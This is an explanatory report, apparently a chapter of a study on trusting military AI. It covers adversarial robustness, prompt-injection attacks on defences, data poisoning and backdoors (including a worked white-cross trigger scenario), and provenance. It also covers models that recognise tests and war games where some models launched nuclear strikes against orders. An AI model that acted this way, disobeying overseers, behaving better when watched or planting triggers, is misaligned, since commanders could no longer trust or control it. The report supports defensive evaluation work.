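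A detector's worst-case performance can be much lower than its average. Suppose a red team tries ten patterns of camouflage net, and the detector finds 90% of launchers under nine of them and 20% under the tenth. Its average is 83%, which satisfies the 80% robustness claim in its trust model. An enemy who discovers the tenth pattern will use it on every launcher, and the detector will then find 20% of them.

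The White House's definition of robustness doesn't specify which of these two figures matters. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a research plan drawn up with two civilian agencies, makes this clear by defining adversarial robustness as keeping intended performance "under deliberate attack from a thinking adversary".

### Randomized smoothing

Engineers can sometimes use bound propagation or *randomized smoothing* to guarantee that no change in S will alter an answer. Randomized smoothing doesn't rely on the network's internals, so it works with a network of any size. Engineers make many copies of a tile, add random noise to every pixel of each copy, run the detector on all of them, and take the most common answer. The noise is much larger than the opponent's changes and masks them.

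Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the commonest answer stays the same for every change smaller than a radius R:

R = (s/2)(F(pA) − F(pB))

Here s is the standard deviation of the noise, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Across noisy copies, the detector gives its most common answer with probability pA and its second most common with probability pB. F is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so it converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

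If s = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, then F(0.99) is 2.326 and F(0.01) is −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

The proof uses the worst-case detector consistent with these probabilities. For that detector, changing the tile by a distance d reduces the margin of 2.326 standard deviations by d/s. A change of 0.5 reduces it to 1.326, so at least about 91% of the noisy copies still produce the original answer. A change of 1.16 reduces it to zero, so the guarantee falls to 50% and the majority could switch.

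Nobody can calculate pA exactly, so engineers estimate it by sampling. If the detector labels all 299 noisy copies of a tile "launcher", they can claim with 95% confidence that pA is at least 0.99. Doing this for 100,000 tiles takes about 30 million runs of the detector.

### What the radius covers

The distance in the theorem is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. On the usual scale of 255 levels, a radius of 1.16 is about 297. An opponent could reach that distance by changing 100 pixels by about 30 levels each, or all 4,096 pixels by between four and five levels each. The guarantee holds even if the opponent knows the model's weights.

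Camouflage changes an image by far more than the certified radius. A net that covers 200 pixels and changes each by 60 levels moves the image a distance of about 3.3, and a painted patch of 8 by 8 pixels that changes each by 100 levels moves it about 3.1. The detector may still recognise the launcher in either case, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that it will.

Engineers can get a larger radius by adding more noise, but this makes the classifier less accurate. Even s = 0.5 shifts a typical pixel by roughly half the brightness scale. Cohen and colleagues measured the trade-off on photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. *Certified accuracy* is the share of photographs that the smoothed classifier gets right and provably would still get right after any change within the radius.

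| Noise level s | Radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 57% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 57% | 19% |
| 1 | 3 | 44% | 12% |

*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later methods that enlarge the certified radius or certify regions of other shapes. As with bound propagation, someone still has to define a region that contains every change an adversary could make with nets or paint.

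### The best scores against known attacks

Most defences come with no guarantee. The most successful, *adversarial training*, generates adversarial inputs during training and teaches the network to answer them correctly. Researchers then attack the finished network, and if they fail, they have shown only that those attacks don't work.

RobustBench publicly ranks image classifiers by how well they withstand a standard set of attacks. In its best-known test, the classifiers sort small photographs into ten classes, and the attacker may change each brightness value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

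| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.78% | 0% |
| An entry from 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| An entry from October 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| The leader in April 2026 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The leading model loses only about one point of ordinary accuracy in exchange for its robustness. It still misclassifies about 6% of unaltered photographs, and 26% when an adversary alters them. With 100 classes, the best model on RobustBench has an ordinary accuracy of 75.22% and a robust accuracy of 42.66%.

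Reported robust accuracies are upper limits, because a better attack can only lower them. One entry's score fell from 71.28% against the standard attacks to 64.20% when researchers tried others. The leading ten-class model dates from 2024, so either progress has slowed or researchers have lost interest in competing.

### Prompt injection

An opponent can attack a language model with ordinary writing. In *prompt injection*, the opponent plants text where the model will process it, like the intruder's persuasive sentence in a log file, and the model follows it as though it came from the user. In a *jailbreak*, the user tries to get round the developer's rules. According to CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026), the interface between Maven and its operators relies on Claude to search and summarise battlefield data. If those data include intercepted messages or captured documents, the enemy wrote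 some of the text the model processes.

Smoothing has no obvious counterpart here, because nobody can define a small region around a document that contains every text an adversary might add. Developers have tried other defences, many of which looked excellent when tested against a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection using adaptive attackers, which observe the result of each attempt and revise the next one.

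The attackers beat most of the 12 defences more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations of most defences reported attack success rates near zero. Two defences that rearrange or mark up the prompt let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks but over 95% of the adapted ones. Adapting the attacks raised their success rate from 2% to 96% against a model trained to resist injection. Attackers also got past three of the four separate detectors that screen the text more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth 71% of the time. More than 500 people competed to break the defences and succeeded in every scenario. On a subset where both competed, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the people, collectively, in all of them.

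Later tests of other people's defences mostly had similar results. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that defences with low failure rates on fixed attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups, each meant to keep a secret. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed.

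Researchers who test their own new defences get better results. *AttriGuard* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded in 4 of 61 cases with one model and 6 of 61 with another, and that more attempts didn't help the attacker. *CounterSteer* (2026) cut an adaptive attacker's success to about a quarter of the undefended rate. *MINE* (2026) let through 4.76% of attacks in one set of documents and 23.20% in a set with longer contexts. These improvements may not last, because most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke also had good results from their inventors. An agency should therefore wait for somebody else to attack the new ones.

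An attacker's persistence matters as much as skill. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's figures for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, doing programming work. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred would succeed 99% of the time, so some tasks must have been much harder to attack than others. Still, an agency that quoted only the 4.7% would badly mislead its commanders, so agencies should report the number of attempts with any resistance figure.

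A robustness claim also needs a date, because a defence can get weaker as attackers improve, even if nobody changes it. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) used increasingly capable models as attackers and found that the defending models resisted less as the attackers improved. OpenAI has said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

One of the nine set-ups, which used ordinary code to check each answer before delivering it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. If the tests were independent, the 3/p bound would put its failure rate below one in 5,000, but an attacker's attempts aren't a random sample of what the next attacker will try. Engineers can examine the code, which is a better reason for confidence. Such a filter can block a secret that engineers can describe exactly, but it can't detect whether planted text has slanted a summary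 of enemy messages.

### DARPA's two programmes

DARPA began *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception* (GARD) in 2019 to develop defences against broad categories of attack. DARPA's summary of the programme, *GARD*, describes existing defences as effective only against particular attacks. It lists what GARD produced, including a platform for repeatable tests, a software toolbox, and a collection of pictures of physical patches designed to fool object detectors. It states no overall conclusion and doesn't claim that anyone found a broad defence. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported that DARPA had passed defensive tools from GARD to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office. Two years later, *AI Forge* still listed credible measures of adversarial robustness among the things researchers have to invent.

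The second programme, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness* (SABER), is building a red team to attack military systems in realistic conditions. DARPA's *SABER* states that the programme is needed because nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, so the risks to fielded systems "remain largely unknown". DARPA does not appear to have published any findings yet. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a plan for nine months of exercises with unmanned ground vehicles, followed by the same with drones. The software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year SABER contract in May, so full results may not arrive before 2028. DARPA (2025) excluded language models from the exercises, so the results will provide little evidence about prompt injection.

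### Would a real opponent bother?

SABER exists partly because of a reasonable objection that the laboratory evidence may not hold on the battlefield. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) points out that in most demonstrations, researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model. A real enemy may be able to do neither, and he could lose a launcher if an experiment fails. He also has easier options, such as parking the launcher in a barn or jamming the satellite's data link. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages SABER, told SIGNAL Media that people have concentrated too much on the model and too little on sensors, data links and the surroundings. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* similarly argues that military AI creates no new kinds of vulnerability beyond existing cyber risks.

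The objection is strong when the attack consists of tiny changes to pixels. An enemy would already need access to the agency's computers to make such changes directly in a satellite picture, and with that access he could delete the tile instead. Randomized smoothing and RobustBench therefore deal mainly with an attack that the launcher detector is unlikely to face.

Nets and paint are different because they are cheap. An enemy without access to the weights of the agency's detector could train his own on commercial satellite pictures, find a net that defeats it, and hope that the agency's detector has the same weakness. Nobody seems to know how often this would work in the field.

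The objection is weaker still for language models. An attacker only has to write something, can easily try again, and, if the agency uses a commercial model, may be able to rent the same one to practise on. The people who beat every scenario in the competition had only limited information about their targets.

The lack of publicly confirmed attacks offers little reassurance. RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, a study of five scenarios for the British Foreign Office, warns that a deliberate attack may be hard to distinguish from an ordinary malfunction. An agency could therefore record a successful attack as a detector malfunction.

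For the robustness row of the trust model, the agency could pay a red team to hide real trucks from the detector, first with no details of how it works and then with full details. If the detector finds 85% of the trucks in the first trial and 30% in the second, the agency has learned how much its robustness claim depends on keeping those details secret.

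## Integrity: provenance, poisoned data and hidden behaviour

An enemy who can reach a detector during development can plant a mistake and exploit it when he needs to, rather than having to search for mistakes in the finished detector. The integrity claim in the launcher detector's trust model is that nobody has done this, and that the detector in use is the one the agency examined.

Ken Thompson's lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) is the classic account of how hard such tampering is to find. Programmers write *source code*, which people can read, and a program called a *compiler* translates it into instructions that a computer can run. Thompson altered a compiler so that, whenever it translated the login program of the Unix operating system, it added a second password that he knew. The change did not appear in the login program's source code, but anyone who read the compiler's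 source code would have found it.

He therefore made the compiler also recognise its own source code and insert both alterations when translating it. He could then delete the alterations from the source, because the corrupted compiler would produce another corrupted compiler even from clean source code. Inspecting source code can't show that a program is clean if the tools that built it are corrupt. The lecture's subtitle suggests that trusting the people who wrote the software may be more important.

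### What corresponds to the compiler

The readable part of the launcher detector is the code that defines the network and runs the training, and an agency can check it. The agency can also compare the network's design with published ones and ask the supplier to justify any difference, so tampering with the design is fairly easy to find, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). This is the final report of TrojAI, an IARPA programme on hidden behaviour in models. IARPA is the research agency of the US intelligence community.

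But the weights also depend on the training images, their labels, the random numbers used to start training and, often, an earlier model trained by somebody else. Like a compiler, these help determine what the code produces, and an attacker can corrupt any of them without touching the code. The corruption can also pass from one model to the next, as it did between Thompson's compilers. Reese and colleagues describe an attack called BadEncoder, which tampers with a general-purpose image model so that the hidden behaviour carries over to models other people build on it.

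A learned component is harder to check for tampering than a compiled program. A suspicious buyer can rebuild a conventional program with a different compiler or, with enough effort, read its machine instructions one by one. Nobody can read weights that way, and few buyers can repeat the training. Web pages in the training data may have changed or disappeared, and training a large language model again would cost about as much as it did the first time. Even a faithful repeat usually produces a different file, because of small differences in the order of the arithmetic, so a mismatch wouldn't prove tampering.

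### Poisoned data and backdoors

*Data poisoning* means changing a model's training data to change what the model learns. A *backdoor* is planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen *trigger* is present. Researchers most often plant backdoors by poisoning, but someone with access to a model's weights can also plant one by editing them directly. Researchers have done this to a language model using only 15 examples.

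Suppose the company that labels the launcher detector's 100,000 training tiles employs someone who works for the enemy. He picks 200 tiles that contain launchers, edits a small white cross onto the roof of each launcher, and labels the tiles as empty. The detector may learn from these tiles that a launcher with a white cross is not a launcher. Testing would not reveal this, because the detector still finds 95% of ordinary launchers and the test set contains no crosses. Months later, the enemy paints white crosses on its real launchers so that the detector will miss them.

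Testing the detector on additional ordinary images would not reveal the problem. A red team that hid trucks under nets would also miss it unless someone happened to try a white cross.

A second person who checked the labels might notice launchers in tiles marked as empty. *Clean-label* poisoning avoids this because the attacker alters the examples less obviously and uses only correctly labelled ones. In a *semantic* backdoor, the attacker leaves the images unaltered and mislabels those that share a natural feature, such as a red car, which then becomes the trigger. TrojAI's researchers also planted a backdoor that made a simulated vehicle chase an obstacle it should have avoided. The trigger was other objects moving in formation around the vehicle, so an attacker would not need access to its software once it was in use.

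### The 250-document study

Language models train on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker can buy an expired web address that a well-known dataset still links to and put his own content there. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data to poison a model. That was somewhat reassuring, because larger models train on more data, so the attacker would need more poisoned text.

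Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, trained language models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. They also varied the amount of clean data for the two smallest sizes and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

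The planted behaviour was harmless. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until a trigger phrase appeared, then produce gibberish. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then several hundred random *tokens*, the word fragments that language models process. The researchers measured the gibberish by its *perplexity*, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success.

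The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If the attack had required 0.1% of the training data, the share used in earlier work, the attacker would have had to write about 155,000 such documents for the largest model.

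The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in two other experiments. In one, Souly and colleagues taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they *fine-tuned* finished models (trained them further on a smaller set of examples) to comply with harmful requests after a trigger.

The study doesn't show that 250 documents could plant any behaviour in any model. The leading commercial models are probably much larger than 13 billion weights. Gibberish was convenient because the researchers could measure it without further training, but it is a crude behaviour. A filter for random text might remove the poisoned documents. Making a model leave one enemy division out of its summaries could take more or fewer examples. Further training on clean data also weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how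 the poison had been mixed in. Still, publishing 250 web pages is easy, and an agency can't assume that a large training set protects a model.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

A search may miss a backdoor because the searchers were not skilled enough. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some cases no practical search can find the backdoor, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

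They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret *backdoor key* that lets it get whichever decision it wants on any application by changing a few insignificant digits.

The definition involves three procedures:

- *Train* is the honest method. It takes the data and returns a classifier h.
- *Backdoor* takes the same data and returns a classifier h* and a key k.
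- *Activate* takes an input x and the key k, and returns a very similar input x* for which h* gives the opposite answer: h*(x*) = −h*(x), where the two possible answers are 1 and −1.

The backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the classifiers that Backdoor produces from those that Train produces. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which rules out trying every possible key.

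The theorem has two versions, which differ in what the buyer can examine. In the *black-box* version, which covers every classifier, the buyer can only submit inputs and see the answers. The supplier adds a check that changes the answer when a valid digital signature is hidden in the fine detail of the input. Finding an input that reveals the backdoor is then as hard as forging a signature, so ordinary testing will not find one. A buyer who can open the model might still notice the check.

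In the *white-box* version, the buyer has the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this version for two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer of random ReLUs. Both rely on a large set of random numbers, and the supplier chooses numbers with a secret pattern in them but otherwise follows the prescribed training method on the prescribed data. To distinguish these from ordinary random numbers, the buyer would have to solve a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) for the first kind of model, or one about finding a hidden group in a random network for the second. These problems have not been proved hard, but nobody knows an efficient way to solve them.

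The white-box version doesn't cover deep networks like the launcher detector, or large language models. It also concerns a dishonest supplier who controls the training, not an outsider who can only poison the data. Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoning would probably leave traces. The attacker needs precise control over the input, which is easy on a loan form but very hard when a satellite photographs a truck through haze. But the theorem does rule out a general test for backdoors that works on every model, so an agency that finds nothing wrong with a model from an untrusted supplier still has to allow for a backdoor.

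A buyer can sometimes make a backdoor harmless without finding it. He could provide the random numbers for training himself and demand a mathematical proof that the supplier ran the training correctly, but such proofs take a lot of computation and don't help if the supplier also designs the training. He could also add noise to every input, as in randomized smoothing, but this works only if he knows roughly how large the attacker's changes can be. A little extra training may not help, since the signature-based backdoors can survive it.

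An October 2026 preprint, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), is more encouraging about poisoning. It considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. If training can learn the trigger rule from those labels, a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples can learn it with the same training procedure. In experiments on language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the attacker's and defender's success rose together for an easy rule, and both stayed at chance for a hard one.

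The proof assumes that the defender already has examples that trigger the backdoor. For the launcher detector, the defender would need pictures of launchers with white crosses and would have to know that the detector fails to detect them. An agency might have this evidence after an attack, and could then check its other models for the same trigger. Kaneko does not claim that anyone could find the backdoor beforehand.

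### What TrojAI measured

TrojAI tested how well people can find backdoors in practice. From 2020, government testers built more than 19,000 models, about half with backdoors. Research teams received some of these models, were told which ones had backdoors, and wrote *scanners*, programs that examine a model and estimate the probability that it has a backdoor. The testers then ran the scanners on models the teams had never seen.

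Some scanners looked for statistical oddities in the weights. Others used *trigger inversion*, which works backwards from a suspicious answer to find a trigger that produces it. For the launcher detector, such a scanner might search for a small patch that makes the detector miss launchers wherever the patch appears, and might find something like a white cross. Trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models.

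The usual score was the AUC, which is the chance that a scanner rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. These are the best results for trigger inversion in six rounds:

| Models scanned | Round | Models in the hidden test | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 |
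| Classifiers of positive and negative text | March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 |
| Object detectors | February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 |
| Detectors of malicious Android apps | November 2023 | 120 | 0.99 |
| Classifiers of network traffic | February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

The perfect score for language models is limited evidence, because the test was small and used only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. If six of the 12 models had backdoors and a scanner caught all six, the bound for tests without a failure would only put its miss rate below 39%. When the testers tried the four best teams' scanners on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Such backdoors still matter, because an enemy with 50 launchers might be satisfied with one that hides half of them. However, scanners for an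 earlier set of question-answering models did almost as well on less reliable backdoors as on reliable ones.

Backdoored models may be rare, so even a scanner with a high AUC can raise mostly false alarms. A scanner that catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones could have an AUC of about 0.96. In a public collection of 10,000 models, ten of them backdoored, it would catch nine of the ten and wrongly flag 999 clean models.

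Some false alarms point to real weaknesses. A shortcut that a model learned by accident, such as a launcher detector's reliance on concrete, can behave like a backdoor although nobody planted it. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts *natural Trojans*. An enemy who noticed this one could park on sand. For the agency, it may not matter much whether the weakness is sabotage or an accident, except when it decides whether to keep the supplier. (Undesired objectives that arise without an attacker are a separate problem, which concerns steerability.)

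Removing a backdoor proved harder than finding one. TrojAI scored each treatment by multiplying the share of the backdoor's success it eliminated by the share of normal performance it preserved. A treatment that cut a trigger's success from 100% to 20% and the model's accuracy from 95% to 90% would score 0.8 × 0.947, or about 0.76. One method scored more than 0.9 on image classifiers, but the best score on the published leaderboard for language models was 0.52.

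Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal remains unsolved and that a scanner built for one kind of model often fails on another. They call large language models a "security crisis" because the possible triggers are too numerous and too subtle for existing scanners. This is consistent with the perfect score, which came from fixed trigger phrases in fairly small models. They recommend combining careful data sourcing, checks on a model's origin, filters and monitoring, since no single safeguard is enough.

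They also write that nobody is currently seeing hidden triggers outside the laboratory, and that scans of public collections have not revealed a coordinated attack on widely used systems. This is somewhat reassuring, but the scanners might have missed a backdoor, and an attacker with a good one would keep it unused until it mattered.

### What signatures and records can prove

Because inspection can't rule out hidden behaviour in a model, agencies also examine its *provenance*, the record of where it came from and who has handled it. The simplest tool is a digital signature. The supplier runs the weights file through a *hash function*, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint that changes if even one weight changes. The supplier then signs the fingerprint with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature against the file. If the check succeeds,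 the file is the one that the holder of the private key signed.

For the launcher detector, the supplier could sign the weights, the threshold and the tile-cutting program together, and the agency's software could check the signature each time it loads them. This would stop some realistic attacks. Researchers have shown that an attacker could offer a tampered model under a name similar to a trusted model's. Others gained access to private models through flaws in Hugging Face, a large public collection of models. In either case, a signature would expose a substituted file, as long as the attacker had not stolen the key and the agency knew whose key to expect.

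A valid signature shows who signed a model and that the file hasn't changed since, but not that the model is free of backdoors. If a labeller has added white crosses to the training images to plant a backdoor, the supplier will sign the resulting detector without knowing. Ken Thompson could also have validly signed the compiler described in "Reflections on Trusting Trust", which inserted a backdoor into the login program.

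Dataset records go back a step further. The agency can store a fingerprint of every training tile, along with its source, its labeller and any later change. Nobody can then alter a tile unnoticed, and if the agency discovers that one labeller was a spy, it can find all his tiles and every version of the detector trained on them. The records can't show that a label was right, so somebody has to look at the tiles again. If 200 of the 100,000 tiles are poisoned, a second labeller who checks about 1,500 at random has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If only 20 are poisoned, he has to check about 14,000. For the largest model in the 250-document study, a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document would require reading about 1.2% of the training text, or three billion tokens.

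A *software bill of materials*, or SBOM, lists the components inside a program. When someone finds a flaw in one component, an agency can look up which of its systems contain it. A similar list for a learned component would name its datasets and the earlier models it was built on. The agency would have to rely on the supplier to compile the list honestly, and even an honest supplier can't list anything it doesn't know about.

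The Pentagon adopted part of this idea in an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that software teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they use "to generate or test software", and include them in an evidence package "analogous to the SBOM". This wording covers the AI tool that helped write the tile-cutting program, but it does not obviously cover the pictures that trained the launcher detector.

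A coding tool resembles a compiler in that it turns a programmer's request into code, but unlike Thompson's compiler, it produces source code that people can read. The instruction treats that code as "unverified input" and requires a person to approve any AI-generated change that affects security or safety. A careful reviewer with enough time could catch a planted password that would have been invisible in Thompson's case. The instruction also directs the department to consider existing open-source and commercial software before building its own, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. That saves money but increases the number of outside suppliers whose work the department has to trace.

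In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and allied agencies issued guidance called *AI Data Security*, which recommends tracking where data came from, using hashes to detect changes, and signing authorised revisions. These are sensible measures against an intruder who alters files, but they offer much less protection against a supplier who is dishonest from the start.

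For the integrity row of the trust model, the agency could therefore provide strong evidence that the detector's files have not changed since the agency examined them, and weaker evidence that they were clean then. The weaker evidence would consist of a second labeller's check of a sample of tiles, a scan result together with the scanner's known error rates, and whatever the agency knows about the people who collected and labelled the images.

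An agency that rents a language model hosted on the supplier's computers never holds the weights, so it can't compute their fingerprint and must rely on the supplier to tell it which version is running. Even if the supplier announces every change, the agency still needs a way to refuse or reverse one, which is a matter of controllability.

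## Steerability: whether conduct under test predicts conduct in use

An agency may know exactly which version of a language model it is running, and have good evidence that nobody has tampered with it, and still be wrong about what the model will do. Suppose a company wants a cyber-defence agent that removes intruders, and trains it by rewarding it for every alert it resolves. Closing an alert without investigating it earns the same reward as removing an intruder, so the training may produce an agent that is very good at closing alerts. That agent is capable, and its weights are the ones the company signed. It may also be robust, if no planted text can distract it from closing alerts.

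Steerability concerns whether a system pursues the objectives it is given. An *objective* here is the result that a system's actions tend to bring about across many situations, including some its designers never considered. It needn't involve a wish or a feeling. An agent whose objective is to close alerts and one whose objective is to remove intruders may act identically on easy alerts but differ on hard ones, so the agency would normally construct some hard alerts to test the agent. The agency can learn which objective the agent pursues this way only if the agent acts the same when nobody is testing it.

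### The argument from test-dependent behaviour

The worry can be put in three steps:

1. A test result carries over to real use only if the model behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it.
2. Some models can tell a test from real use.
3. So when one of those models passes a test, the result is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

The first step is slightly too strict, because if a model behaves almost the same in both settings, tests still give a good approximation of its conduct in use. The conclusion also doesn't follow, because a model that can recognise a test may behave no differently during it. The argument does support a weaker conclusion, that testers who can't rule out a difference should allow for one.

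A hypothetical example can show how much they should allow. An agency thinks there is a 10% chance that a new agent would exceed its authority in a real emergency, and runs an exercise to find out. An agent that respects its limits always passes, while one that doesn't has a 20% chance of passing by luck, unless it recognises the exercise and behaves well for that reason.

| If the agent would exceed its authority | Its chance of passing | The agency's estimate after a pass |
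|---|---|---|
| It never recognises the exercise | 20% | 2.2% |
| It has an 80% chance of recognising it, and a 50% chance of being the kind that then behaves well | 52% | 5.5% |
| It has an 80% chance of recognising it, and then always behaves well | 84% | 8.5% |

In the worst case, a pass barely moves the estimate from 10%. More exercises help if they are different enough. If the agent has an independent 80% chance of recognising each exercise, ten passes lower the 8.5% estimate to about 2%. If the exercises all share some sign that they are tests, so that an agent that recognises one recognises them all, the estimate stays above 8% however many the agent passes.

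A failed test keeps more of its value as evidence than a passed one, because in this example only an agent that exceeds its authority can fail. In practice, failures are harder to interpret, because a model may also behave badly when it detects that an exercise has no real consequences.

### Whether models can tell

Researchers call the ability to distinguish tests from real use *evaluation awareness*. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in 12 models. They collected 746 records of models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which came from tests. The AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5. In each of the three commercial families they tested, the newest model scored highest.

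These scores probably overstate how well a model recognizes an ordinary test, where nobody asks whether it is in one. The test records were also mostly short questions and answers, while the real records included more long coding sessions, so a model could score fairly well by noticing the kind of task. The real records came from public sources, and nobody has measured how well a model could tell an exercise from actual traffic on a military network.

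Some models bring up being tested without being prompted. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of its runs. They also cite Anthropic's finding that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model because it mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

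An agency can make its tests harder to recognise by building them from its own records. OpenAI researchers have tried something like this by taking real conversations, removing the last answer and having a new model write its own. For a cyber-defence agent, the equivalent would be to replay last month's alerts. Li and colleagues suggest reporting how recognisable a test is alongside its results. A commander could then at least see whether a pass is closer to the first row of the table or the last.

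### Whether they act on it

The evidence that models behave differently once they recognise a test is more mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) collects several earlier findings. In one experiment, only five of 25 models showed a difference of more than one percentage point in how often they complied with requests under two conditions. Another found that a model's saying it is in a test has limited effect on what it does next. But there is evidence that some models shift towards what they take to be the training objective when they think someone is observing their answers.

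Other researchers found the internal signal that goes with recognising a test, and when they strengthened or suppressed it, the model's behaviour on safety tests changed. This is better evidence than a correlation because they changed only the signal. But it comes from particular models, and the 25-model comparison suggests that many others would show little effect.

So if an agency knows nothing else about a model, the middle row of the table is a better guess than the last one. But the agency can't assume that either row applies to all language models, or that a finding about one version holds for the next.

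### Language models in war games

A planning staff that consults a language model in a crisis would want to know whether the model tends to recommend escalation. The usual test is a war game, and the results illustrate how much a model's conduct can depend on the test, even without deception.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is still the study people cite most often. In each run, one model played all eight fictional nations, choosing over 14 turns from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers didn't tell the models that it was a simulation, and said their actions would have real consequences. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly and even in a scenario that began without a conflict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now long out of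 date, and Rivera and colleagues warned that the wording of the prompts had probably affected the results.

*Nuclear Deployed* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 later models in 14,400 simulations designed so that being helpful would conflict with avoiding harm and being honest. According to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, some of the models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and stronger reasoning did not remove the behaviour. The disobedience matters more for steerability than the strikes do. A model that recommends a strike may only be answering the question, but one that launches after being ordered not to has failed to pursue the objective it was given. Scenarios built to provoke a conflict can show that such disobedience is possible, but not how often an agency should expect it.

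More recent games show how easily the results shift. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had three models play 21 simulated nuclear crises against one another. In games with no deadline, Claude Sonnet 4 won every time against its rivals and GPT-5.2 never did. With a deadline, Claude won a third of its games and GPT-5.2 won three-quarters. Each model played only 12 games against rivals, so the exact shares are unreliable, but one model that had seemed passive became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when time was about to run out. An agency that had tested it only without deadlines would have misjudged it. No model conceded or withdrew in any game, and Payne described nuclear use as "near-universal", mostly with battlefield weapons, in a summary quoted in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026).

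In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) report results that sound very different from Payne's. They put multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, and nearly all of these were threats. Part of the difference must come from the format, since Payne's games ran for many turns and had a winner.

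Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times with the options in a different order. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they were advising North Korea. Three models chose nuclear options more often when the question included extra sentences about a threat to the nation's survival and a possible nuclear strike. Jensen and colleagues argue that researchers should attribute a tendency to a model only if it holds when they repeat the question or reorder the answers. By that standard, many claims that a model is "hawkish" are premature.

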